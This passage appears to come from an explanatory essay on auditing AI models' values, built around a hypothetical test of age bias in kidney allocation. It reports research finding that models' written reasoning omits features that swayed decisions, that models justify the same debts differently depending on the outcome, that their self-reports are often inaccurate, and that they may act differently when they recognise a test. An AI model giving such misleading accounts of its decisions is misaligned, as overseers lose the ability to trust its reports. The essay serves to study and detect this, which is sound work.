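In a simpler test, Freedman and Toni asked models after each choice which attribute had mattered most, and compared the answer with the attribute that mattered most in a regression on the same model's earlier choices. The regressions predicted 80% of new choices, but the two attributes matched only 61% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they weren't answering at random. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the regressions.

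Asking which principle a system follows is even less useful. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on the allocation of resources for rare diseases and reports that all of them put justice ahead of other values. But they mostly chose a version of justice that distributes resources equally rather than one that gives more to people in greater need. Someone who knows only that a system favours justice can't predict whether it will toss a coin or help the sickest patient.

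### Comparing what models endorse with what they choose

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares language models' stated preferences (the principles they give in answer to general questions) with their revealed preferences (their decisions in detailed scenarios). *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that most such decisions are hypothetical too, so its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The kidney tests are also hypothetical, so they don't show which patient a model would pick when its output affects a real waiting list.

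The gap between the two kinds of preference also depends on which answers the tester allows. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers ranked the 16 values by each method and measured how well the two rankings agreed. When models had to pick a side in both tasks, agreement varied widely. When models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, agreement generally rose, for instance from about 0.2 to 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. When they could give those answers in the dilemmas too, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models.

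That last result is based on few answers for many of the models. They answered "equal preference" or "depends" in most of the dilemmas, and the researchers left those answers out because a ranking can't use them. The rest were a poor basis for a ranking, so the result doesn't mean that the models contradicted their stated values.

In the kidney test, leaving out neutral answers would be a serious mistake, because a system that follows a rule of equal treatment would give them. Suppose a system tosses a coin in 95 out of 100 pairs and picks the younger patient in the other five. If the tester counted only those five, the system would appear to favour the young every time. The tester should report how often the system tosses a coin, as well as the choices it makes when it doesn't.

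A designer can translate a model's fitted weights into words instead of asking the model to describe itself. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that does this automatically and lets people correct the description. In an experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people, the corrections made the model better at predicting choices it had not seen. A hospital could use a similar method to show survey respondents that a system has learned "prefer the younger patient even when both patients would live equally long", and ask whether they meant that. If the weights were inaccurate, the description would be too.

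### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a doctor might read it to see whether age affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the features that change decisions appear in this reasoning. They made two versions of each file that differed in one feature, and looked for decisions that flipped. If a feature has no effect, flips in each direction should be about equally common. If the decision flips in favour of one group in 60 files and in favour of the other in 30, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

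One experiment added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. When it approved one version of an application and rejected the other, it could describe the same debts as manageable when approving and too high when rejecting.

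Models differ in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, so a mention doesn't prove that a feature affected the decision. To check their method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and not to mention doing so. They detected 85% of these preferences.

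The method counts a feature as mentioned only if the reasoning refers to that feature, so it can miss reasoning that names a proxy for age. If a model turns down older patients and cites "long-term graft survival", that might be its real reason or a more acceptable substitute for age, and the text alone can't show which.

### Tests that look like real files

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed how much realistic detail can change a model's choices. The researchers gave models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and told them not to discriminate. In a simple hiring task, the models treated the groups almost equally.

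The researchers then added details from real employers, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture. With the same instructions against bias, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With details from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, and came back when the instructions limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates.

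Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the simple test. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they removed that language. They also found no mention of race or gender in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where its decision flipped with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

A hospital should therefore repeat the age test with the documents, instructions and answer format that its staff will use, including the number of patients competing for each kidney. In realistic files, it is harder to change one feature alone. Changing "30" to "70" may leave a 70-year-old with a newborn baby, and correcting the family history changes a second feature. Arcuschin and colleagues used another model to screen their altered files for unintended differences and had to discard 42% of the features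 they had planned to test. The simple pairs are still worth running because they show more clearly what caused a difference. Realistic files reduce, but do not remove, the risk that a model will act differently because it recognises a test.

### What inspecting the model adds

If researchers hide patients' ages and the system still favours those with more life-years, its choices alone may not show whether it values the extra years or uses them to infer who is young. Researchers with access to the system's internal workings can look for an answer there.

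A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference as the direction representing race. During the hiring task, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two averages along this direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

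The researchers also removed the names and added a university to each résumé, such as Howard, which is historically Black, or Georgetown, which is mostly white. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. Neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had found using other texts, greatly reduced this preference. This is good evidence that the models were using the university as a sign of race and not just of academic quality.

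The same method could test whether a model is inferring age. A researcher would find the direction for age in files that state it, then neutralise that direction in files that don't. If the preference for patients with more life-years shrinks, the model was probably inferring age. But the direction for age may overlap with the one for frailty, so neutralising it could also remove medical information that the model should use. The researcher could check for this by testing whether life-years still affect the model's choices between patients of the same age as much as before.

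Internal evidence can also help a tester decide whether to believe a model's report. Atkinson and colleagues measured which parts of a model mattered when it made a choice and which mattered when it reported how much weight it gave each feature. The overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same parts mattered to the same degree. They could measure this without knowing what the reports said. So far the method works for small additions to a single model, trained on invented shoppers with simple preferences. Nobody knows whether it would work for a commercial model's account of how it treats old patients.

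### Which results would settle the question

If a system still chooses the younger patient when the prognoses are equal, across hundreds of different files and with the patients listed in either order, then it is giving weight to age itself. This result would be decisive as long as the system also responds to changes in the stated life-years. But it would not show that the system had learned the public's tradeoffs. To show that, the system would have to weigh features in similar ratios to people and switch to the older patient at about the same point.

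If the system tosses a coin whether or not the life-years differ, but gives priority to a patient who has waited much longer, the best explanation is that it has learned to treat patients equally. If it tosses a coin then too, it may only be avoiding decisions.

The most common results will probably be less clear. If the system favors the younger patient when the file gives no prognosis, it may be counting age itself or using age to estimate life-years. If it chooses younger and older patients equally often when their prognoses are equal, that rules out a large weight for age, but the system may be either treating patients equally or using proxies.

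Even the full regression can fail to distinguish between two rules. If the weight is zero for age and positive for life-years, the system may count life-years whatever the reason for them, or it may follow the milder principle that age alone should not count, which allows a doctor to consider an illness that shortens life. To tell these rules apart, the tester can keep the life-years at 26 and 10 and change only the reason the second patient gains fewer. In one version the reason is a heart condition, and in the other it is only that the patient is older. A system that counts life-years regardless of the reason will choose the first patient both times, but one that follows the milder principle will toss a coin when age is the only reason.

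Whatever the result, a hospital would have to keep its test files unpublished so they don't end up in training data, and run them again on each new version of the system.
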